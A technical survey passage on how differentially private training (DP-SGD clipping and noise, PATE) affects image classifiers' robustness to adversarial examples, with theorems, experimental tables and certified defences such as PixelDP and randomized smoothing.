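At r = 4/255, one private model classified 68.85% of images correctly and the other 0.16%, even though both have the same privacy guarantee and their clean accuracies differ by only about three points. No one could have predicted this large difference in robustness from ε and clean accuracy alone.

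The table also shows that a study could easily reach either conclusion about privacy, depending on how the settings are chosen. The private model is more fragile than the ordinary one when the settings are chosen for clean accuracy. When they are chosen for robustness, it is slightly more robust at 2/255 and much more robust at larger r, but it loses 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

Much of the difference between the private models comes from the size of their updates. If nearly all gradients are longer than C, both the signal and the noise in an update are proportional to the learning rate times C. This product was 0.4 for the accurate model (4 × 0.1) and about 0.016 for the robust one (0.0625 × 0.25). The robust model therefore moved about 25 times less per step. (The paper's appendix also lists a learning rate of 4 and C = 0.0625 for the robust model. This is probably a slip, since another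 model with the same product, 0.25, kept only 1.6% accuracy at 4/255.)

A separate experiment supports this explanation. Bu and Zhang rescaled every gradient to length 1, so that only the learning rate set the size of an update. They tried eight learning rates at ε = 2.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at r = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% |
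| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% |

Going from 1/64 to 1/2 raised clean accuracy by 3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 54 points. An engineer who tuned only for clean accuracy would pick the least robust model in the table. With ordinary training, robust accuracy also fell, from 79.6% to 41.8%, as the learning rate rose from 1/16 to 2, while clean accuracy stayed near 94%.

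The noise also affects robustness, but how much depends on the settings. With settings chosen for clean accuracy, robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0.16% at ε = 2 to 9.69% at ε = 4 and 28.09% at ε = 8. With settings chosen for robustness, it stayed between 68.85% and 71.08%.

Any search for good settings that trains on the private data leaks additional information, as Demelius and colleagues (2025) stress in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. Changing C or the learning rate does not alter the ε of a single training run, but an engineer who trains many models on the private data and keeps the best one has used that data many times. An ε of 2 for the chosen run therefore does not cover the search, unless the engineer tuned on public data or included the search in the privacy accounting.

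### Networks with every layer trained privately

The pretrained layers of the CIFAR-10 model were the same with and without privacy, so DP-SGD's noise could affect only the last layer. Bu and Zhang also trained whole networks. They trained from scratch on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using settings chosen for clean accuracy. They also took networks pretrained on ImageNet and adjusted every layer on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of faces, to recognize whether a person was smiling.

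| Data and network | Attack limit | Ordinary | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | none | 99.2% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, small network | r = 16/255 | 82.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 85.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | none | 89.8% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | r = 4/255 | 64.5% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | none | 91.9% | 80.1% | 85.1% | 88.5% |
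| CelebA, ResNet18 | r = 2/255 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| CelebA, vision transformer | none | 92.9% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| CelebA, vision transformer | r = 2/255 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 10.4% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the private networks were more robust at every ε in the table, despite lower clean accuracy. On MNIST, the result depended on ε. On CelebA, the attack succeeded against nearly every network, private or not. Always guessing the more common class would score at least 50% on this two-class task, so a score near 1% means the attacker could reverse almost any prediction. At 4/255, all the CelebA networks scored 0.01% or less.

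Bu and Zhang describe the private CelebA networks as almost as robust as their ordinary counterparts, if not more so. This is true of the L-infinity results, but those accuracies were so close to zero that there was little room for a difference. Under a weaker attack, with an L2 limit of 0.25, the ordinary ResNet18 kept 66.9% accuracy and the private one at ε = 2 kept 47.0%. This 20-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap in accuracy without an attack.

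The CelebA results do not prove that training every layer makes a private model fragile, because the ordinary networks were just as fragile at 2/255. The CelebA and CIFAR-10 experiments also differ in other ways. Bu and Zhang had not carefully searched for robust settings on CelebA, and its images were larger, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Each has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image, so shifting every value by 2/255 gives an L2 change of about 3.0 on CelebA and 0.43 on CIFAR-10.

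### Why the studies disagree

Clean accuracy explains only part of the disagreement. Boenisch and colleagues removed it from the comparison and still found large losses at C = 10. On Fashion-MNIST, the networks with lower clean accuracy even did better under attack.

Training settings explain more of the results. The worst results in Boenisch and colleagues' study came from large clipping norms at a fixed learning rate, and the worst private CIFAR-10 model in Bu and Zhang's came from settings that maximized clean accuracy. Bu and Zhang's theorems about linear classifiers explain how clipping can sometimes help. They generally advise combining a small clipping norm with a large learning rate, but their own robust CIFAR-10 model used a larger clipping norm and a much smaller learning rate than the fragile one.

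The settings also do not fully explain the different results on MNIST, since the learning rate times C was 0.05 in both Tursynbek and colleagues' study and Bu and Zhang's. At r = 16/255, or about 0.063, PGD fooled Bu and Zhang's private network (ε = 2) on 21% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 17% for their ordinary network. Tursynbek and colleagues' figures at r = 0.1 were 37% and 19%. The two studies used different networks, batch sizes and attack limits, and Bu and Zhang also used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

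Pretraining helps because it supplies features that DP-SGD would otherwise have to learn through noise, a benefit that is not specific to robustness. If the engineer then trains only the last layer, the noise cannot damage those features. But good features are not enough to make a model robust, since the fragile model with 0.16% accuracy had the same pretrained layers as the robust one.

The choice of attack can also change the ranking. Bu and Zhang used only gradient-based attacks, which masking can defeat, but these included APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared the two on networks trained to resist attack, and APGD lowered robust accuracy by up to half a percentage point more than the best version of PGD. The difference was far larger in Bu and Zhang's Fashion-MNIST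 tests, mainly for the ordinary network. Replacing PGD with APGD cut that network's accuracy at 4/255 from 64.4% to 53.4%, but lowered the private network's at ε = 2 only from 69.7% to 67.1%. Ordinary PGD had therefore understated the private network's advantage.

The robust CIFAR-10 model had the same accuracy, 68.85%, under APGD and PGD. Its accuracy kept falling as r grew, to 39.63% at 8/255 and 1.20% at 16/255, without the levelling off that Boenisch and colleagues saw in masked models. These results are some evidence that the robustness is real, though a boundary attack would be a better check.

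### Later experiments

No published study appears to have directly repeated any of these three sets of experiments. Bao and Bindschaedler note that the reproducibility of private machine learning has received little attention, and their own replications measured accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, trained private networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but reported results under attack only for networks trained on adversarial examples.

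Xu and Chen (2026) report the most recent attack results in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. They trained networks with DP-SGD at ε = 3 and C = 0.1, and attacked them with PGD at r = 4/255. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%, a drop similar to that of Bu and Zhang's private network at ε = 2 (98.0% to 95.8%). On CIFAR-10, it fell from 58% to 3%. These results show that the CIFAR-10 network was fragile, but they don't show that private training made it fragile, because there was no non-private network for comparison.

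Xu and Chen also shrank the MNIST digits by adding a border to each image and resizing it to its original dimensions. As the share of padding rose from zero to 75%, clean accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, while accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. They take this as support for their theory that private models are more fragile when the useful features are weak compared with the training noise. But a smaller digit also gives the attacker more background pixels to alter and leaves fewer pixels that carry information, so a network trained without privacy might also become less accurate under attack.

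There is even less evidence for PATE, as no published experiment appears to have tested a PATE student against adversarial examples. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) attacked PATE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST to measure its privacy. The attacker adds a mislabelled record to the training data and looks for its effect on the ensemble's answers, but does not alter any inputs to cause mistakes.

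Some PATE students could be more robust than DP-SGD models because they were trained with virtual adversarial training, a method for learning from unlabelled data. For each input, the method finds the small change that would most alter the network's predictions, then trains the network to give similar predictions before and after the change. Papernot, Song and colleagues used it to raise accuracy with few labels, and nobody seems to have measured whether the resulting students resist attacks.

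A useful test would compare each PATE student with one trained on the same inputs but with labels from a noiseless teacher vote. If both students used the same network and training method, any difference in robustness would come from the privacy noise and the queries the ensemble left unanswered. A third student, trained on the correct labels, would show how much the teachers' mistakes matter. The test should include a boundary attack and transferred examples, since experiments on DP-SGD models have already shown that attacks based on gradients alone can give misleading results.

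## Mathematical models of how clipping and noise change robustness

Mathematical analyses of private training have compatible results, though they seem to disagree about robustness, much as the experiments do. Bu and Zhang analyze clipping without noise, and give conditions under which a private linear classifier is more robust than the most accurate linear classifier. Xu and Chen attribute reduced robustness to the privacy noise, and derive an upper limit on a network's loss under attack that rises with that noise.

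### Two classes and one trainable number

In Bu and Zhang's model, each record has d features and belongs to one of two equally common classes. In the narrow class, every feature is normally distributed with mean −μ and standard deviation s. In the wide class, the mean is μ and the standard deviation is Ks, with K greater than 1. The classifier adds the features and an intercept b and chooses the wide class if the total is positive. By symmetry, the best linear classifiers weight all features equally, so Bu and Zhang fix the weights at 1 and train only b.

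An attacker who may change each feature by up to r can move the total by dr towards the wrong class. The error rate under attack is therefore

R_r(b) = ½Φ( (b − d(μ − r)) / (s√d) ) + ½Φ( −(b + d(μ − r)) / (Ks√d) )

where the first term covers the narrow class and the second the wide class. The intercept that minimizes it is

b_r = (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) · d(μ − r) − K · √( 4d²(μ − r)²/(K² − 1)² + 2ds² ln K/(K² − 1) )

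Setting r = 0 gives b₀, the intercept with the highest clean accuracy. As r grows, b_r falls steadily, so the most accurate classifier is never the most robust one.

For example, take two features with μ = 1, s = 0.2 and K = 4. Before adding b, the totals for the narrow class cluster around −2 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and those for the wide class around 2 with a standard deviation of 1.13. The most accurate intercept, b₀ = 1.09, puts the boundary at −1.09, close to the narrow class, and gives a clean accuracy of 99.8%. An attacker with r = 0.3 can move any total by 0.6, which is about two standard deviations for the narrow class but only half of one for the wide class. Many narrow-class records then cross the boundary, and accuracy drops to 92.3%. Lowering b to 0.70, the best value against this attack, moves the boundary away from the narrow class. This raises robust accuracy to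 98.1% and lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

### How clipping can hold the intercept at a robust value

Bu and Zhang argue that clipping can keep b below b₀, in three steps:

1. With only b to train, each record's gradient is a single number. Wide-class records push b up and narrow-class records push it down.
2. At a robust intercept, more of the wide class lies near or beyond the boundary, where gradients are large. Ordinary training adds up the full gradients, so b rises towards b₀.
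3. With a small enough clipping norm, every gradient shrinks to the same size, C. The two classes have equal numbers of records, so their pushes cancel and b stays where it is.

Suppose two wide-class records push b up by 0.9 and 0.3, and two narrow-class records push it down by 0.2 each, for a net upward push of 0.8. Clipping at C = 0.1 reduces each record's push to 0.1, so the net push becomes zero.

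The same cancellation would happen at any other intercept where all the gradients exceed C, so the argument explains how b can stay at a robust value but not why training would take it there. Bu and Zhang also set the noise to zero, reasoning that it adds variance to the gradient without changing its average. They support the conclusion with a simulation that includes noise. With 10,000 records, ε = 15 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the private intercept was close to the most robust one for r = 0.075.

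### The two theorems

Bu and Zhang's Theorem 2 concerns any private intercept b_DP below b₀. For some attack size r* > 0, it is the best possible intercept:

b_r* = b_DP, and so R_r*(f_DP) = min R_r*(f) over all linear classifiers f

The proof is short. As r grows, b_r falls continuously from b₀ without limit, so it must pass through b_DP at some point.

That point may lie at an attack size where no linear classifier is useful. In the example, an intercept of −0.49 is the most robust choice for r = 1. But an attacker that strong can move the centres of the two classes to the same place, so even the best linear classifier is wrong 35% of the time.

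Theorem 3 instead fixes the attack size r and compares the private classifier with the most accurate one, f₀. If

(K² + 1)/(2K) · r < |μ − r| + |μ| and b_r < b_DP < b₀

then

R_r(f_r) < R_r(f_DP) < R_r(f₀)

The private classifier is more robust than f₀ but less robust than f_r, the best classifier for that attack. Any intercept with higher clean accuracy than b_DP has lower robust accuracy. With μ = 1 and K = 4, the condition on r holds up to r = 0.64. Both theorems also apply to L2 attacks, with r/√d in place of r.

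Neither theorem depends on how the engineer chose the intercept b. Someone who set b to 0.70 by hand, with no privacy protection, would get the same robustness. The link to privacy rests entirely on the claim that DP-SGD puts b in the right range. Bu and Zhang give arguments and simulations for this claim but do not prove it.

Clipping can also push b too low. In the two-feature example, a direct calculation shows that training b with the logistic loss, a standard choice for two classes, gives b ≈ 0.19 without clipping, already below the robust value of 0.70. Clipping at C = 0.1 lowers b further, to about −0.32, and robust accuracy at r = 0.3 falls from 96.0% to 91.5%. With larger fixed weights, training without clipping would end closer to b₀. Whether clipping helps therefore depends on details of training that the theorems do not specify.

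The model is also a poor guide to deep networks. DP-SGD's noise vector gets longer as the number of parameters grows, so it is shortest in a model with one parameter. Bu and Zhang say their most robust CIFAR-10 models fit the setting of the theorems because they trained only a final linear layer. But that layer has many trainable weights, and an attacker changes pixels, which pass through the pretrained network before reaching it.

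### Noise in a two-layer network

Xu and Chen study a small convolutional network with many trainable weights. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One patch contains random noise, and the other contains a feature, which is a fixed pattern u that indicates the class. Each class has a common feature and a rare one. The network has m filters for each class, and each filter is a list of d weights. A filter multiplies each number in a patch by the matching weight, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). The class's score is the average output of its filters, summed over the two patches.

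The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio,

F = ‖u‖ / ν

where ν is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. In terms of the noise multiplier σ, ν is σC divided by the batch size. With σ = 1, C = 1 and batches of 100, a feature of length 2 has a ratio of 200. Doubling the noise halves the ratio and doubling the batch size doubles it.

Xu and Chen's upper limit on the clean loss has three parts. One shrinks as training continues, and another shrinks as the training set grows. The third part comes from privacy noise and is inversely proportional to F and to the feature's share of the training data, so it is largest for weak and rare features.

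For an attacker with a limit of r in the Lp norm, they add a further term to this limit:

O( [ ηTC/m + η√(Td)·ν/m + √d·s₀ ] · r · d^(1 − 1/p) )

The O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. T is the number of training steps, η the learning rate and s₀ the standard deviation of the random starting weights. (The published theorem omits η, but the proof includes it.) The three terms in square brackets limit how long the filters' weight vectors can become:

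- **ηTC/m** comes from the clipped gradients. In the worst case, every update points in the same direction, so this term grows in proportion to T.
- **η√(Td)·ν/m** comes from the privacy noise. Independent draws partly cancel, so their sum grows only with √T. The factor √d appears because every weight gets its own noise.
- **√d·s₀** is the typical length of a filter before training.

The factor outside the brackets converts the attacker's limit into an L2 length, but it is larger than necessary. For an L-infinity attack it equals d, when the exact conversion needs only √d, so the bound is 28 times too loose for a patch of 784 values. The proof also does not seem to justify dividing the noise term by m, since every filter receives full-size noise.

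Keeping ε fixed also requires ν to grow with √T, so the noise term grows in proportion to T, like the clipping term. Since ν is proportional to C, both terms are also proportional to ηC. Consistent with the formula, ηC was about 25 times larger for Bu and Zhang's fragile CIFAR-10 model than for their robust one.

### False features and growing weights

One of Xu and Chen's two explanations for why noise would make a network easier to fool is that the network learns the noise as if it were a feature. Each noisy update adds a random pattern to a filter's weights, and the filter responds to that pattern even though it is unrelated to the class. For example, if d = 100, T = 100 and ην = 0.01, the accumulated noise in one filter has a length of about 1. An attacker who changes a patch by an L2 length of 0.5 along this pattern can change an active filter's response by 0.5. A random change of the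 same length would typically change the response through the accumulated noise by only 0.05.

The other explanation, that noise makes the weights grow, is incomplete because robust accuracy depends on how large the random patterns are compared with the learned features. A filter with larger weights responds more strongly to a given change in its input, but larger weights alone do not make the network's decisions less stable. Doubling every weight in this network would double an attacker's effect on the scores, but it would also double the correct class's lead. All the decisions would stay the same, although the loss on misclassified inputs would rise.

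### Why a rising upper limit does not show falling robustness

An upper limit can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same or falls. For example, the limit on a network's loss could rise from 2 to 3 while the actual loss stays at 1. Xu and Chen's adversarial theorem therefore shows that noise could increase the loss under attack, but not that it does.

They also prove a lower bound on the expected clean loss, and this bound rises with the noise if there is enough training data. The bound also holds under attack, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. But it only shows that noise makes the model worse overall, not that altered inputs do more damage.

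Training without privacy noise can also produce fragile networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes a setting in which a two-layer ReLU network could withstand input changes of size about √d, but ordinary training converges to a network that much smaller changes can fool. Attributing a private network's fragility to the noise therefore requires comparing it with a similar network trained without noise.

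*Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* (Ghazi, 2020) proves nearly tight bounds on how many training examples an algorithm needs to learn a linear classifier that withstands L2 attacks while protecting privacy. Achieving both goals is harder than achieving either alone. This result applies only to algorithms that must meet both requirements, so it does not imply that a DP-SGD model trained only for clean accuracy will be more fragile than an ordinary one.

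### Experiments with noise, padding and rare classes

Xu and Chen's most direct test of the noise used artificial data that matched their model. They trained networks on 450 examples at several noise levels and attacked them with PGD at r = 0.02. The loss under attack rose with the noise for some classes and groups, but loss can rise without any change in the networks' decisions.

Xu and Chen used the shrunken images in their padding experiment, at ε = 3 and r = 4/255, to imitate a lower feature-to-noise ratio. They also repeated the MNIST test with a vision transformer. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

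| Padding | MNIST, LeNet | MNIST, vision transformer | CIFAR-10, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97%, 95% | 93%, 78% | 58%, 3% |
| 26% | 97%, 89% | 93%, 77% | 54%, 2% |
| 50% | 95%, 50% | 93%, 66% | 51%, 1% |
| 62% | 94%, 20% | not reported | 48%, 0% |
| 75% | 86%, 1% | 91%, 20% | 46%, 0% |

Padding reduced LeNet's robust accuracy long before it had much effect on clean accuracy. The transformer was less robust than LeNet on the original digits but more robust at 50% and 75% padding.

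The table has no row for networks trained without privacy. Bu and Zhang's MNIST results provide a rough comparison for unpadded digits. At the same attack size, their non-private network kept 97.9% accuracy, about two points more than their private one at ε = 2. There is no such comparison for padded digits, where the large losses occur, or for this CIFAR-10 network.

Xu and Chen also tested the prediction that privacy harms rare classes most. They trained on 3,000 images of each MNIST digit except 5, and varied the number of fives. With 3,000 fives, clean and robust accuracy on that digit were both 97%. With 500 fives, clean accuracy was 93% and robust accuracy 83%, and with 100 they were 71% and 60%. This fits the prediction, but a network trained without privacy would probably also do worse with so few examples, and this experiment too did not include one for comparison.

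### When noise improves accuracy

Noise during training can also help. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a two-layer network similar to Xu and Chen's, with inputs that combine a feature patch and a noise patch. They compare ordinary gradient descent with a version that adds bell-curve noise at every step but does not clip. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the feature divided by the typical length of the noise patch, so it measures noise in the data rather than the noise added for privacy, as Xu and Chen's ratio does.

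In the range of ratios that Shi and colleagues analyze, ordinary training can fit the training set almost perfectly by memorizing the noise patches, but it barely learns the feature, and its error on new inputs eventually stays at 11% or more. This happens because the network's activation function, a smoothed ReLU, is nearly flat just above zero. A filter that responds only weakly to the feature therefore gets almost no gradient from it and hardly improves. Random noise can push some filters past the flat part, after which they learn the feature quickly. With suitable settings and early stopping, training with noise brings this error to at most 1%.

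The proof assumes that inputs have very many dimensions. For a network and training set the size of those in the simulation, with 100 filters and 1,000 examples, one condition requires the number of dimensions, d, to exceed a constant times 10¹⁴. The simulation used d = 2,000 and still showed the effect. At the highest level of data noise, ordinary training reached 75% accuracy on new inputs and the noisy version reached 95%. At the lowest level, both reached nearly 100%.

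The privacy guarantee is weaker than the accuracy result might suggest. Under Shi and colleagues' formula, 100 steps at the highest level of data noise would give an ε of about 42 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Without clipping, the formula also depends on records having lengths typical of the assumed distribution, while DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any record.

Xu and Chen describe their work as complementary, since it covers inputs with moderately many dimensions. The two papers also measure different things, because Shi and colleagues test only unaltered inputs. Their theorems and simulations do not address whether a network that has learned the real feature is harder to fool than one that has memorized noise, though it may well be. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Ding and others, which found that private training needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio than ordinary training to learn the feature,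 and that when ordinary training memorizes noise, private training often does too.

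## Certifying predictions by adding noise to the input

Adding noise at prediction time can prove that a particular prediction is robust. Clipping and noise during training can make a model more or less robust, but they can't provide this proof by themselves. In 2018, Lecuyer and colleagues used the definition of differential privacy to build PixelDP, a defence that proves that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the model's answer for an image. A later method, randomized smoothing, gives a stronger proof with the same noise.

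### An image as a database of pixels

PixelDP treats one image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is at most r. The trained network stays fixed, but it adds fresh random noise each time it receives an image and then returns a score between 0 and 1 for every class. With enough noise, these scores are (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the pixels, so neighbouring images produce similar distributions of scores.

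A single noisy run is unreliable, so PixelDP predicts the class with the highest expected score, meaning the average over all possible noise. Let A_k(x) be the random score of class k on image x, and let x′ be any neighbour of x. The certificate takes three steps:

1. The expected value of a score between 0 and 1 is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Differential privacy limits that probability for every t, so E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x′)] + δ.
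2. If k is the top class on x, its expected score on x′ is therefore at least (E[A_k(x)] − δ)/e^ε. Swapping the two images shows that any other class i scores at most e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ on x′.
3. The prediction cannot change if the lowest possible score of the top class is still above the highest possible score of every other class.

Rearranging the last step gives the condition that PixelDP checks:

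E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · maxᵢ E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ

where the maximum is over the classes other than k. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, the top score must be more than e, or about 2.72, times the runner-up. Scores of 0.75 and 0.25 pass, because 2.72 × 0.25 is 0.68. An attacker could lower the first to 0.455 at worst and raise the second to 0.412. Scores of 0.70 and 0.30 fail, because 2.72 × 0.30 is 0.82.

The check is conservative, so failing it does not mean that an attack exists. In the second example, the worst cases are 0.425 for the top class and 0.495 for the runner-up. These cannot occur together if the scores always add up to 1, because with δ = 0 a class that scored zero on the original image also scores zero on its neighbours. The top two scores must therefore add up to 1, so the top class would keep at least 0.505 and win.

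The condition already includes the worst effect δ can have on the expected scores, so a positive δ makes the condition harder to meet but does not give the certificate a chance of failing. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values in Lecuyer and colleagues' main experiments, a runner-up score of 0.05 requires a top score above 0.555.

The amount of noise depends on r. If the noise goes straight into the pixels and follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be

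r · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

for ε up to 1. To protect against an L2 change of 0.1 with the same ε and δ, every pixel value needs noise of about 0.25. The noise can also go in after the network's first layer, provided the designer limits how much that layer can magnify a change to the image. By post-processing, the guarantee then covers everything the later layers compute, however complicated they are. This only works if no connection bypasses the noise.

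The ε in these formulas applies to pixels and does not protect training records. Lecuyer and colleagues trained their networks with the usual loss and optimizer, without clipping the gradient of each record, so a PixelDP network can memorize its training data as much as any other network. A PATE ensemble uses up some of its privacy budget with every answer, whereas PixelDP can run the same image through the network hundreds of times without increasing ε. The average of those runs only has to estimate an expected score that has already been proven stable, not keep the pixels secret.

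### PixelDP on ImageNet

PixelDP was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small autoencoder (a network that reproduces its own input) with a noise layer inside it, and placed it in front of an existing Inception-v3 classifier instead of retraining that classifier from scratch. They then briefly fine-tuned the classifier while keeping the autoencoder's weights fixed.

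Noise designed for L2 changes of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 68.3%. The resulting model had a certified accuracy of 59% for changes below 0.09, meaning that for 59% of test images, its answer was correct and provably unaffected by any such change. Noise designed for larger changes lowered clean accuracy further, to 57.7% for changes of 0.3 and 37.7% for changes of 1.0.

The models withstood actual attacks far larger than those they could certify against. A Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 reduced the unprotected classifier to 11% accuracy, while the model designed for a limit of 0.1 stayed above 60%. To keep the random noise from distorting its gradients, the attack averaged them over 20 noise draws at each step. The gap could mean that the attack was too weak or that the certificate was too cautious. Later mathematical work showed that the certificate was too cautious.

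### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise and replaced the proof. Their method starts from any classifier f and adds bell-curve noise to every value in the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = argmax_c Pr[f(x + z) = c], with z drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, not DP-SGD's noise multiplier. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. The prediction is certain to stay the same for every change of L2 length below

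R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With the same noise and probabilities, the PixelDP formula certifies a radius of only about 0.195.

The proof asks which classifier would suffer most from the attacker's change. Adding a change of length r to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. All that the defender knows about f is that it assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst such f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with class A entirely on the side that the cloud is leaving. For this f, the probability of class A falls to

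Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%. The formula closely resembles the one for the best attack on a single step of DP-SGD, because both describe how well one can distinguish two bell curves with different centres. In DP-SGD, one record's clipped gradient separates the centres, and here the attacker's change to the input does. PixelDP's bound is looser because it summarizes the two curves by a single pair of ε and δ, which loses information, and then assumes two worst cases at once.

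This is the largest radius that p_A and p_B alone can guarantee. For any input change larger than this radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed prediction changes. A larger certificate therefore requires either a base classifier that gives more consistent predictions under noise or more information about its behavior.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. But the noise is spread over as many independent directions as there are values, and the proof depends only on the component along the attacker's change, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

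The base classifier has to recognize images under this much noise, so engineers train it on noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues found that PixelDP networks trained without noise had a certified accuracy near zero. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images, choosing the best of several noise levels for each attack size, and got the following results.

| L2 change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
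|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

The abstract of a talk by Cohen and colleagues also gives a certified accuracy of 59% for changes below 57/255, or about 0.22. PixelDP had reached the same accuracy for changes below 0.09. The two systems used different classifiers, so the new proof may not explain the whole improvement.

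### Estimating the probabilities by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large neural network, so both methods estimate it from many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure works as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
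3. From this count, compute a lower limit for the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit p is above 1/2, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The last step assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up has all the remaining probability, 1 − p. The chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image is at most 0.1%, and it comes only from the sampling, because the theorem has no failure probability.

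For the same rate of agreement, more samples give a larger certified radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. If 90 of 100 agree, the limit drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit is only 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 samples, this restricts the radius to about 3.8σ, so a model with σ = 0.25 cannot certify a change of 1.0, however robust it is.

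On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set this way at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Predicting a class without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy, but the model abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also target abstention, since a change slightly below the certified radius may push the top two classes close to a tie, so that the system often abstains even though the smoothed prediction has not changed.

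Several recent papers try to avoid or reduce the sampling. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict how often each class would win under noise, then calibrates those predictions once so that the resulting radii hold with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates with marginal guarantees, which hold on average over many inputs instead of for each one separately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to reduce the computation that sampling requires. An average guarantee may be enough to estimate a model's robustness on a test set, but it is weaker protection for a single decision, particularly if an attacker can choose inputs on which the proxy is wrong.

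### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues' radius is already the best possible for given probabilities, so later work on smoothing has concentrated on raising those probabilities. Better training makes a large difference on easy data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that on MNIST, with σ = 0.25, plain randomized smoothing certifies 69.0% of digits against L2 changes of 0.75, while SmoothMix, a training method designed for smoothed classifiers, certifies 96.9%.

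Another approach uses a diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise, to restore each noisy copy of the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the restoration does not weaken the certificate. An engineer can therefore combine two existing models without retraining either for the task. On MNIST, a pretrained combination of this kind reaches 90.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75.

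*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) again uses differential privacy in the proof. It treats the image as the private data, which the denoiser accesses through noisy steps that use up a fixed privacy budget. The experiments used ImageNet and a classifier with 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, the same trade-off PixelDP had in 2018. Other proofs also use the pixel-level definition. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, assume it when they compare two classifiers that first recognize attributes such as colour and shape.

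Predictions can also be certified without the random noise that smoothing needs. An engineer can build a network so that no score changes by more than a constant L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of change in the input. If the top class leads by m, the prediction stays the same under any change shorter than m/(2L), which is 0.5 when L and m are both 1. The certificate takes a single run of the network and has no sampling error, but the constraint limits what the network can learn. *LiST* (2026) notes that fixing L at 1 often prevents a network from producing the large leads that certification requires.

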